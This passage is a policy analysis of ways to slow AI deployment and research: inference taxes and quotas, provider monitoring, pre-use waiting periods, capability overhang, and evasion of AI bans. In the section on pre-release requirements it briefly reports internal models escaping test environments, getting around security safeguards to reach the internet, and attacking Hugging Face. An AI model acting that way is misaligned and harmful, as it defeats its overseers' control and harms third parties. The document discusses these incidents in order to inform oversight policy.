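| What is taxed | Inference by systems above a capability threshold | Sales of AI use throughout the country |
| What sets the rate | The system's capability, once AI is visibly replacing workers | Unemployment caused by AI, or the change in real wages |
| Who measures it | A central body, or automatic triggers agreed in advance | An independent labor-market body |
| Claimed effect | Slower job losses, plus revenue as taxes on wages shrink | Gains whether AI replaces workers or helps them |

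Calero admits that nobody has a good measure of capability to attach a tax to. The threshold would also become less useful over time. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. If the government keeps the threshold constant, cheap and ordinary models will soon cross it. If the threshold rises with the frontier, last year's best models become tax-free even though they can still do the same jobs.

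Choi and Connell's rule requires an estimate of how much unemployment AI has caused. The House bill avoids this by using overall unemployment, but a recession that AI didn't cause would also raise the tax. Real wages are easier to observe, though they also fall when fuel prices jump. The government will learn of layoffs only after they have happened, whichever measure it picks.

Choi and Connell argue that people who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up should both commit to the proposed rule in advance. That may be true of people worried about jobs, but a rule that subsidizes AI whenever wages rise would do little for someone worried about cyberattacks.

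### A worker, an agent and a falling price

Suppose a firm pays a worker $30 to process an insurance claim. An AI agent can do it with 10 million tokens at $2 per million, or $20, plus $5 for a person to check the result. The total is $25, so the firm uses the agent. A 30 percent tax on inference would add $6 and bring the total to $31, so the firm would keep the worker. A charge of 60 cents per million tokens would have the same effect. The House bill's opening rates would add at most 60 cents per claim, so the firm would still use the agent.

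Now let the price fall. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If the price per token falls that fast and everything else stays the same, the firm's choice looks like this:

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
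| Inference for one claim, before tax | $20.00 | $1.54 | $0.12 |
| Agent's full cost with a 30% tax | $31.00 | $7.00 | $5.15 |
| Agent's full cost with a charge of $0.60 per million tokens | $31.00 | $12.54 | $11.12 |
| Percentage tax needed to match the worker's $30 | 25% | about 1,500% | about 21,000% |
| Fixed charge needed, per million tokens | $0.50 | $2.35 | $2.49 |

The percentage tax shrinks from $6 to 46 cents in a year and to 4 cents in two. The fixed charge stays at $6, but that no longer saves the worker's job because the agent has become so much cheaper before tax. The government would have to raise either tax to protect the job. The percentage rate would have to keep multiplying as inference gets cheaper, but the fixed charge would never need to exceed $2.50 per million tokens in this example, because the firm would then owe $25 in tax even if inference were free.

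A percentage tax can also be expressed as a delay. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a tax that doubles the price of AI returns it to its level about three months earlier. A 30 percent tax equals a delay of about five weeks, and a 2 percent tax about three days. The delays would be longer if prices fell more slowly, and estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. At the slower rate, doubling the price would equal a delay of about seven months.

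Fixed charges also have weaknesses. Epoch AI measured the cost of a result, which can fall because tokens get cheaper or because a model needs fewer of them. If next year's agent processes the claim with a thirteenth of the tokens, the fixed charge falls from $6 to 46 cents, just as the percentage tax does. A charge of 60 cents per million tokens is also a 30 percent tax on a model that sells for $2 per million but a 600 percent tax on one that sells for 10 cents. The highest rates would therefore fall on the weakest models, the opposite of what Calero wants.

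The example also overstates how well taxes work, because it assumes that the worker and the agent cost nearly the same. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) studied firms that substituted AI for labor and found that the AI cost 20 to 25 times less. At that ratio, AI would do a $30 task for $1.20 to $1.50, and the tax would have to be around 2,000 percent to make the costs equal. (The paper cautions that these firms' choices don't show that AI is reducing employment overall.) A tax of ordinary size can therefore delay substitution only where AI is slightly cheaper than labor.

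### Limiting the computing itself

A government could instead cap the amount of inference and let the price adjust. Calero recommends a cap when harm arrives suddenly past some point and a tax when harm grows steadily with use, as job losses probably do. A tax also lets the most valuable uses continue, whereas under a cap the government needs some way to allocate the permitted inference. Keep the Future Human focuses on runaway superintelligence, so it favors a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network, along with a rate limit.

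For ordinary business use, the simplest cap is a quota. If our insurance firm could buy at most 1 billion tokens a day, its agents could process 100 claims, and its employees would have to do the rest no matter how cheap tokens became. But like a fixed charge, a quota restricts use less as models become more efficient. With a model that needs a tenth of the tokens per claim, the firm's agents could process 1,000 claims a day.

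A government could issue quotas as permits that firms can trade, so that the tokens go to whoever values them most. Calero thinks this works less well for AI than for carbon emissions, because a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from, while the harm from a unit of computing varies.

By July 2026, legislators in 12 states had introduced moratoriums on building data centers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms* (2026). Calero objects that a shortage of data centers limits training as much as deployment, and harmless AI as much as any other kind. It would also raise prices much as a tax does, but the extra money would go to the companies that already own data centers, with none available to help displaced workers.

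### Who pays for a tax on AI

Many economists dislike the idea of such taxes. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, accepts that taxing computing would slow automation but objects to its other effects. A standard result in tax theory, from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, is that governments should avoid taxing the things firms use to make other things. Computing is used in drug discovery, fraud detection and weather forecasting, so taxing it makes all of those more expensive and leaves less output to share.

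Such taxes can also compound when AI services are resold. If a developer sells $100 of inference to a software company, which resells it to a consultant, who resells it to a bank, a 10 percent tax on every sale means the bank pays $133, compared with $110 if it had bought directly from the developer. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that a tax like this rewards firms for minimizing taxable inputs rather than producing efficiently.

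Albrecht's second objection is that workers would pay much of the tax through lower wages. If the tax leads investors to put their money elsewhere and build fewer data centers, workers have fewer good tools, so they produce and earn less. Albrecht thinks this gets worse as AI becomes better at replacing labor, because investment then responds more strongly to taxes. The argument is convincing for a nurse whom AI makes more productive, but it is harder to apply to the claims processor in the example, whose wage depends on the agent being too expensive to use instead.

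Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025) treats taxes on consumption as a main source of revenue if AI displaces labor. Brookings' *Future tax policy* accepts a token tax on the same grounds, provided that it applies to final consumers and exempts sales between businesses. The exemption would keep the tax from accumulating at each stage of production, but it would also cover the insurance firm and every other employer deciding whether to replace someone with AI. A token tax designed this way would raise money but do almost nothing to slow job losses.

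People who defend taxing businesses reply that some automation is inefficient to begin with. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that lay off one another's customers. Suppose one of ten similar firms saves $5,000 a year by replacing a worker, and the worker's reduced spending costs the ten firms a combined $8,000 in profit. The firm that automates loses only $800 of that, so it goes ahead, although the ten firms together are $3,000 worse off. A tax of $7,200, equal to the other nine firms' loss, would stop it. In the model, neither a universal basic income nor retraining solves the problem, and more competition makes it worse.

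This depends on AI displacing workers faster than the economy can reabsorb them. If the laid-off worker soon finds a job that pays as well, most of the $8,000 is never lost. The tax in the model also applies only to automation, while a tax on tokens would apply to the nurse's software too.

The other reply is that a tax gives workers more time to adjust. Retraining is slow, and people who lose their jobs can seldom borrow against future earnings, so the same job losses do less harm if spread over ten years instead of two. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) finds that the best tax on robots is zero in its baseline case, but it compares economies that have already adjusted to the change, so while it is good evidence against a permanent tax, it is weak evidence about a temporary one. A bigger problem is that, by the arithmetic above, even a tax that doubles prices delays deployment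 by about three months. The revenue may help displaced workers more than the delay does.

The United States taxes labor at an effective rate of 25.5 percent and software and equipment at 5 percent, according to the MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026). Choi and Connell would close this gap before adding their usage tax, and Albrecht, on the other side of the debate, also wants to close it first. Doing so would remove a reason to automate work that people do about as well as machines, but would matter little where AI is 20 times cheaper than a worker.

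### What computing providers can see

All of these taxes and quotas need someone to do the counting. Companies that run models for customers could do much of it already. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling inference, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon. Fifteen rest on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. The ones that matter most for a tax or quota are these:

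| Measure | Readiness | What it would contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens, including those a model uses to reason | Available now | The amount to tax |
| Tracing requests to an account | Available now | Who owes the tax or has used up a quota |
| Limiting each customer's requests or tokens | Available now | Enforcement of a quota |
| Recording which region handled a request | Available now | Which government may tax it |
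| Sorting requests by the kind of work involved | Two to three years | A rough idea of what customers use AI for |
| Certifying, with secure hardware, which model ran | Two to three years | A rate that depends on the model |
| Measuring the energy used by each request | Speculative | Another possible tax base |

A flat tax or a simple quota needs only the first few rows. Anthropic, for example, already limited customers to between 50 and 4,000 requests a minute, depending on their tier, when Ansari collected the documentation in May. Calero's tax needs more rows, because the government must know which model answered and how capable it is.

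Identifying the customers who use AI models is harder than counting the tokens they use. Some researchers want cloud companies to check the identity of anyone who rents enough computing to train an advanced model, as banks check their account holders. Ansari points out that those customers are few and commit to long jobs, whereas inference consists of many small requests, often generated by other software. Providers' current checks confirm who holds an account but are less thorough than those required of banks. The account holder may also be a software company that resells the model to thousands of firms unknown to the provider.

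A government could limit full identity checks to large customers, which would spare most people from handing over a passport to use a chatbot. But a large customer could then split its use across many accounts to get around a quota, or a tax that begins above a certain volume. This wouldn't reduce a flat charge per token, since the total owed on a billion tokens is the same whether they are used through one account or 1,000.

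How much the tax would intrude on privacy depends on how narrowly the government targets it. A token count reveals roughly as much as an electricity bill, but the requests themselves may contain medical histories, legal advice or trade secrets. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, although approved customers can opt out of having their content stored. If the tax applied only to AI that replaces workers, someone would have to find out what each request was for, by reading it or by asking the employer. The House bill relies on the employer's answer for open-weight models. A company that deploys one pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). An employer that stopped hiring, without laying anyone off, could plausibly deny that it was using the model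 for this purpose.

Ansari assumes in these ratings that the provider is honest and that its customers have low to medium skill. None of the 20 measures is adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. A large American company that owed a token tax would probably report most of its sales, since auditors could compare its token counts with its customers' invoices. But there may be no invoice when a developer uses its own model, and a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no provider to count its tokens.

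## How slowing deployment and slowing research affect each other

A government that slows either deployment or research should expect to affect the other, and not always in the way it wants. Sales help pay for training, so slowing deployment can also slow research. But if only deployment slows, a capability overhang builds up, meaning that models can do more than the public has access to, and those capabilities could be released all at once. Deployment and research are hardest to separate when a developer runs its own model, which is also when a token tax is hard to collect.

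### AI that helps build its successor

In his September essay, Amodei named recursive self-improvement as the main reason that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't retrace most of METR's reasoning.

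Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI's share is below half. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers became more productive would want to give them more computing too. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress depends on both:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If AI doubled the effective amount of labor and nothing else changed, progress would be 46 percent faster. The pace would double only if computing doubled too. A rule against using new models in research would remove only AI's contribution. If Tadepalli is right, the rule would slow research less than METR's figures suggest, and a limit on research computing would slow it more.

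Models used inside a laboratory also tend to have fewer restrictions than the ones customers use. Kwon and Casper note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for some of their research. An internal model may be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the developer's computers.

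### What the law requires before release

Kwon and Casper examined three laws and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026. All four deal with internal use to some extent, and all leave large gaps:

| | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers must assess serious risks throughout a model's life | Detailed reports on a model are due only when it goes on the market |
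| California's SB 53 | Large developers must send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use | Nobody independently checks the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar summaries, and large developers must register | Registration doesn't reveal which models a developer runs internally |
| Proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers must hand over code, data and model weights on request | The ban on deploying a model that doesn't comply applies only when it leaves the developer |

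Some of the gaps come from vague wording. The California and New York laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A model can go from an experiment to a tool that hundreds of employees rely on without anyone making a decision that would trigger the review.

Internal models also change too often for periodic reports to capture. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose and can treat each one as minor.

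Under the federal bill, officials could demand almost anything from a developer, but they would first have to know that it had a model worth asking about. That is harder to know when a model is never released, because it doesn't attract the reviews, complaints and journalists that a product on the market does.

The attack on Hugging Face was a case of serious harm before release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May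 and let the evaluation continue. Constantin adds that Europe's rules may not cover the model.

In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after a similar failure, in which an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

### Waiting periods

Amodei's November essay proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a developer trains a significantly more capable model, during which the developer could not use it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. In the meantime, Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own, which applies to each model that Anthropic decides "advances the frontier of capabilities".

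A delay on deployment needs a defined starting point, since a company saves many versions of a model during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a version's exact weights. For a set number of days afterward, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The required wait would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, such as when the developer needed a new model to stop a harmful one.

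A waiting period would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were taking a test, and a waiting period permits safety testing. The rule therefore also needs to require secure test environments and people who will stop a test when something goes wrong. Amodei also wants companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, which would be more relevant to that kind of accident.

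A waiting period slows research less than its length suggests, because researchers continue to work with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 10 percent faster. In a 14-day wait, researchers do what they could have done in 12.7 days with the new model, so they lose a little over one day. If the new model would double their speed, they would lose seven days. Waiting periods therefore slow research most when AI is accelerating it most. The AI Futures Project thinks this should make waiting periods acceptable to people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, since they would expect the rule to slow research very little.

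Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects of Anthropic's commitments and of the proposed law. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rough estimate for a different policy, which limits how much of a company's computing can go to capabilities research.

| Restriction | When it applies | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | To every improvement | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
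| 60- to 90-day waiting period | To every improvement | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Once | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Cap of 15 percent of computing on capabilities research | Continuously from January 2027 | About a year for the "intelligence explosion", the period of very rapid self-improvement |

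Lifland defines full automation of AI research as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model with superintelligence as the endpoint. In their runs, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. These results fit Lifland's figures reasonably well, but because they come from the same model, the agreement mainly confirms the calculation.

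### Why the estimates are hard to compare

In the table, a two-week wait appears several times as effective as a six-week delay because the wait applies repeatedly until AI can do nearly everything, while Anthropic delays pretraining only once. If the company delayed six training runs by six weeks each, and the effects simply added up, the total slowdown would be 12 to 18 days, about the same as that from repeated 14-day waits by the time AI research is automated. A single 14-day wait at present would probably slow progress by only a day or two.

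The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic is continuing its other research. Staff can keep looking for better methods and use what they find when pretraining starts in January. Lifland suspects the model slightly understates the delay.

His figures for waiting periods are probably generous, because they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's experiment covers one company and only the models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

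The underlying forecast is also very uncertain, and Lifland's figures are the middle of a wide range. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the model that separates two research skills: predicting whether a method that works in a small experiment will also work at full scale, and judging whether a better test score means that a model is more useful in practice, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at both equally fast, it outperforms top experts at nearly everything by June 2027. If it improves at the second skill one sixth as fast, it reaches that level in February 2029. Changing that one assumption moves the date by 20 months, far more than any of the proposed waiting periods would.

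### How long a wait would be long enough

Amodei hopes that slowing down will give alignment research "even an extra year or two." Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would add far less than that. In their results, each additional day of waiting adds about two days of delay. If that ratio held for longer waits, gaining a year would take a wait of about six months.

Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI, so six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. He compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He also assumes that no progress happens during a wait, so by the modelers' reasoning he overstates what Anthropic is offering. He objects most to the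 company's refusal to wait longer unless its competitors do too. He argues that if a company believes it might destroy the world, it should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

Lifland would also like a longer wait, but he thinks the 14-day version is useful practice. This seems right, because Anthropic will have to work out which tasks count as capabilities research and whether its staff can keep to the rule, and any government that wanted a 90-day wait would need those answers. The AI Futures Project itself proposes a wait of perhaps nine months.

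In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare capping the computing that researchers use with making them wait to use new models. They judge the cap to be about as good as the waiting period or slightly better. The cap slows research immediately, while the waiting period becomes more valuable later, so they would ideally use both.

### Requiring release before research

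A company can hold a model back from the public and still use it to build the next one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects leading companies to do this more and more. Preparing a model for customers takes work that contributes nothing to research, such as building safeguards and resolving legal questions. Releasing a model that replaces many workers could also provoke the government. And a gap of a few months between internal and public models matters more as AI improves faster.

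Patel proposes that a developer be allowed to use a model to build its successor only after the public has used it for at least 90 days. Under such a rule, Anthropic's current pause on general releases would also have prevented it from using its new models for research. Slowing deployment would then slow research too, and a company that wanted to speed up its research would first have to make its model safe enough to release.

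Patel argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. This is persuasive if the danger is that the model itself will deceive people or escape control, but less so if the danger is misuse. A completely obedient model could be dangerous to sell because some customers would ask it for help with a biological weapon, yet fairly safe in the hands of vetted employees. Patel replies that a company whose monitoring can't catch such a customer can't be trusted to catch a rogue model in its data center either. But vetting users is also a safeguard, and it works much better on a few thousand employees than on hundreds of millions of strangers.

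A release requirement could also help competitors. The AI Futures Project notes that Chinese companies distill American models, meaning they train their own models on the outputs, and that they would have less to copy if American models were weaker. Patel suggests that public versions could refuse to help with advanced AI research. That would stop a rival from using the model as a researcher, but not from copying its other abilities.

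A long waiting period might produce a similar result without requiring companies to release their models. If a company had to wait nine months before using a model for research, it would have little reason to keep the model off the market that long. The AI Futures Project expects the public would often get a model before the company's own researchers could use it, the reverse of what happened with Mythos.

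### How sales pay for research

None of these estimates accounts for lost sales. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that computing power grows at a fixed pace whatever developers earn, about 180 percent a year according to ronbodkin. But limits on deployment could change how much computing power developers can afford.

Larsen and Dean give an example of how a company might divide its computing: 64 percent for capabilities research and 19 percent for customers, with the rest going to safeguards, other research and idle time. Suppose a government barred this company from serving any customers. At first, the 19 percent would be free for other uses. If the company moved all of it to capabilities research, that research would have 30 percent more computing, and by Tadepalli's formula progress would speed up by about 12 percent.

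The loss of income would take longer to affect research. The company would already have bought or leased its current computers, but it would have less money for the next ones. Once its total computing had fallen 23 percent below the planned level, research would have no more computing than it would have had without the ban. With planned growth of 180 percent a year, the company would reach that point when it fell three months behind schedule. A brief ban could therefore speed up research, while a long one would slow it down unless someone else paid for the computers.

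Most real limits would be milder, because a company that could not release a new model could still sell its old ones. Those would lose value quickly if competitors kept releasing better or cheaper models. If the limit applied to everyone, customers would have fewer alternatives, and the old models would earn money for longer.

A government could try to prevent spare computers from going to capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that takes computing from its customers and gives it to safety research. AI still reaches each level of capability on the same date, so this slows deployment without slowing capabilities research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, the best such plan in Gan's main example lowers it to 51 percent. But Gan assumes that the company has already committed to buying its computers.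 If losing customers led it to buy fewer computers, it would have less computing for everything, including safety research.

### When research continues without sales

Investors may fund research even if sales fall. Patel argues that a leading company would earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a bit more of its current AI. An investor who believes this will care about sales mainly as evidence that the technology works. Anthropic's shares traded at $98.85 on the morning it announced its delays, compared with $83 when it went public, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. At that price, the company could replace much of its lost income by selling more shares.

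Investors might be less patient with a long hold on deployment, especially if they could not tell when it would end. A government that barred an AI from hospitals and offices for years would remove much of the reason to expect large profits. The hold would also affect companies unequally. Google and Meta can pay for AI research from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on selling AI or raising money. A limit on deployment could therefore shift research toward companies with other businesses without greatly reducing the total amount of research.

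Governments might also replace revenue lost to a limit on deployment, particularly if they see AI as a contest with China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage is that it has about nine times as much AI computing as China, and that this matters more than being a few months ahead in research. A country with more computing can run more AI researchers and more AI workers in the economy and the military. If Parrack is right, the United States can slow research without losing its main advantage, as long as it keeps building data centers. Limiting deployment would put that advantage at greater risk, because customers pay for many of those data centers. A government that valued the advantage would have a strong reason to make up the shortfall, and research would then continue with less commercial pressure to make the results useful.

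Slowing research can also speed up deployment, because limits on capabilities research free computing power for customers. In one of Larsen and Dean's examples, the share of computing power used for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent, and the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Customers could have well over twice as much AI, probably at a lower price. Someone who fears superintelligence and wants better medicine would welcome this, but someone who mainly fears losing their job to an existing model would not.

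Deployment also gives developers information. ronbodkin quotes a writer, Tom Reed, who argues that outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. A company can check by itself whether a program runs, but it needs real clients to find out whether a business plan works. If Reed is right, a hold on deployment would slow research outside coding even if developers had enough money. The AI Futures Project wants to weaken this link by forbidding companies to train on customers' data while research limits are in force, since additional customers could otherwise help speed up the research those limits were meant to slow.

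### What builds up during a hold

One way to estimate the size of a capability overhang is with METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If this continues during a hold, the horizon at the end will have grown by:

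growth = 2^(months of delay / 3.6)

The table gives the result for holds of several lengths, with and without a research slowdown that makes each doubling take twice as long.

| Length of hold | Growth at the current pace | Growth if research runs at half that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 5% |
| 60 days | 46% | 21% |
| 90 days | 77% | 33% |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |

Few users would notice the difference after a 14-day hold, but after a 12-month hold, users would suddenly go from a model that could do three days of a programmer's work to one that could do six weeks of it.

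The growth rate of time horizons is fairly well established. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated from METR's data that they were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, but growth had not slowed by November. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. With a 10 percent error in the doubling time, horizons would grow between 8-fold and 13-fold during a 12-month hold. The horizon estimates are less certain than the growth rate and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which could bias the trend, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

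A tenfold increase in the time horizon would not mean ten times as much harm or job loss. Most firms would still adopt the new model slowly, but attackers could use it on the first day, so the greatest danger of a sudden release is misuse.

A hold on deployment causes a jump in the capabilities available to the public if it ends for all models at once. Under a one-year moratorium, nobody may release a new model until a set date, when a year of progress arrives together. Under a rolling delay, each model becomes available 12 months after the developer finishes it. Users get nothing new in the first year, but after that each model arrives a year later than it would have without the rule. A jump then comes only if companies stop following the rule or a government abandons it. A waiting period for research is also a rolling delay, so it doesn't end in a jump as long as companies observe it.

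Slowing research can create an overhang too. annawang decided against a rule that would stop developers from training the next version of a model during the wait, partly because their ideas for improving it would pile up and then take effect together. The AI Futures Project has a similar concern about a full pause on frontier training, during which companies could generate data to train on later and people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

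### Time to prepare or time to learn

The argument for holding back a model despite the overhang is that people can use the time to prepare. Project Glasswing is the best example, since it gave defenders about two months to look for flaws before the public had a model like Mythos. A hold is much less useful if nobody outside the company can study the model, because hospitals and software maintainers would spend the year preparing for the AI they already had, while the model released at the end of the year would have ten times the time horizon.

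The opposite argument is that people learn to live with AI by using it as it improves a little at a time. Patel thinks regular releases would help companies fix alignment problems and would alert the public and governments to how capable AI had become. A company that keeps its best model secret may also become so powerful that nobody else can hold it to account. This argument is close to Gans's case for learning through use, and both depend on whether people can recover from the mistakes they learn from.

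These arguments conflict less for short holds than for long ones. In a 14-day hold, users lose very little experience, and defenders gain time to look for the worst flaws. Over 12 months, defenders with access to the model could do a great deal, but everyone else would miss several rounds of learning. A government could reduce that loss by giving defenders access immediately and the public later, or by allowing new models early in low-risk work and holding them back where mistakes could kill people.

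It could also end a long hold gradually by dividing a tenfold increase in time horizon into four releases, each with a time horizon about 1.8 times that of the one before. If the releases came a month apart, users and regulators would have some time to react to each. But the frontier would advance by another 2.2 times in those four months, so the public would need at least one more release to catch up. If the releases were more than about three months apart, the public would never catch up unless research also slowed.

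## How restrictions on use are evaded and undone

A hold on deployment can fail before its planned end. People may evade it and continue the restricted use, or a legislature, government or court may reverse it by delaying, weakening or repealing it. A regulator can respond to evasion with better enforcement, but this can make reversal more likely, because people fight a rule harder when they cannot evade it.

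### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because of how OpenAI collected personal data. The ban began suddenly, lasted about four weeks and applied only in Italy, so economists could compare Italians with people in neighboring countries who still had access.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the first two business days of Italy's ban, Italian users became about 50 percent less likely to publish a finished version of a program, but then recovered. The drop appeared only among users who listed a company or other organization, and broader measures of their output showed no clear change.

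The same economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which instead finds no significant effect on Italians' overall output. The new paper covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison group, and compares four working days before the ban with four during it. On an average day, 23 percent of users produced something, and the ban changed that share by somewhere between a fall of 1 percentage point and a rise of 2.

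Less experienced users did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. The effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that beginners had been losing time to wrong answers they couldn't recognize. But after a correction for the many outcomes tested, only the rise in accepted changes is still strong.

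Many Italians looked for a way around the ban. The simplest was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher on a 100-point index than trends elsewhere in the EU predicted, and over the week they averaged 21 points higher. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9 percent. Not everyone who searches for a VPN goes on to use one, and the economists had no daily data on VPN use. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers, so the ban may have been more effective in offices than at home.

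A longer study suggests that evasion was far from complete. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced coding activity by 6.4 percent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. Beginners' output suffered most, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. The longer window is better evidence on this point, since four days just before Easter is a short time to judge anyone's work. But the 6.4 percent drop reflects only the effect of a partly evaded ban on one product. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout.

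The ban still achieved much of its purpose. The authority wanted OpenAI to change how it handled personal data, and lifted the ban after the company responded to its concerns. OpenAI wanted Italian customers, so the authority had leverage even while some of those customers used VPNs. A government trying to stop Italians from using chatbots at all would have had much less success.

### Unapproved AI at work

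Employers have more control over their staff than a government has over its citizens, but they also struggle to enforce restrictions on AI use. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to using it in ways that broke company policy, such as putting sensitive information into public tools. More than half said they had hidden their use of AI or presented its work as their own.

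Microsoft found in October 2025 that 71 percent of British employees had used consumer AI tools at work without approval, and 51 percent did so every week. Microsoft sells AI tools that employers approve for work, so it has an interest in alarming them about unapproved ones. Unapproved use also includes a lot of use that nobody has forbidden, since only about 40 percent of employees in the Melbourne survey said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI.

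Incentives explain why people break such rules. Suppose that an employee saves an hour, worth $30, by using a forbidden chatbot, and that the employer detects one use in 1,000. The penalty would have to exceed $30,000 to deter the employee, and no employer fines people that much for using a chatbot. The employer would do better to supply an approved tool, which removes most of the reason to break the rule, but then the rule only changes which product people use and no longer slows adoption.

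### Face searches by another department

San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Austin followed in 2020. In May 2024, the Washington Post reported that officers in both cities had asked other agencies to run searches for them. Austin police had received results from a neighboring department at least 13 times. San Francisco police had requested at least five searches, none of which produced a match. San Francisco's department conceded that the requests broke the city's ordinance, but the city imposed no consequences.

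At least 18 searches in about four years is a small number for two large police forces, so the bans may well have prevented most of the use they targeted. But the newspaper could count only the requests that left a record. A suspect seldom learns that a face search led to the arrest, and the department that runs the search has broken no rule of its own, so the people best placed to report a violation are the officers who committed it.

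### Models that nobody can recall

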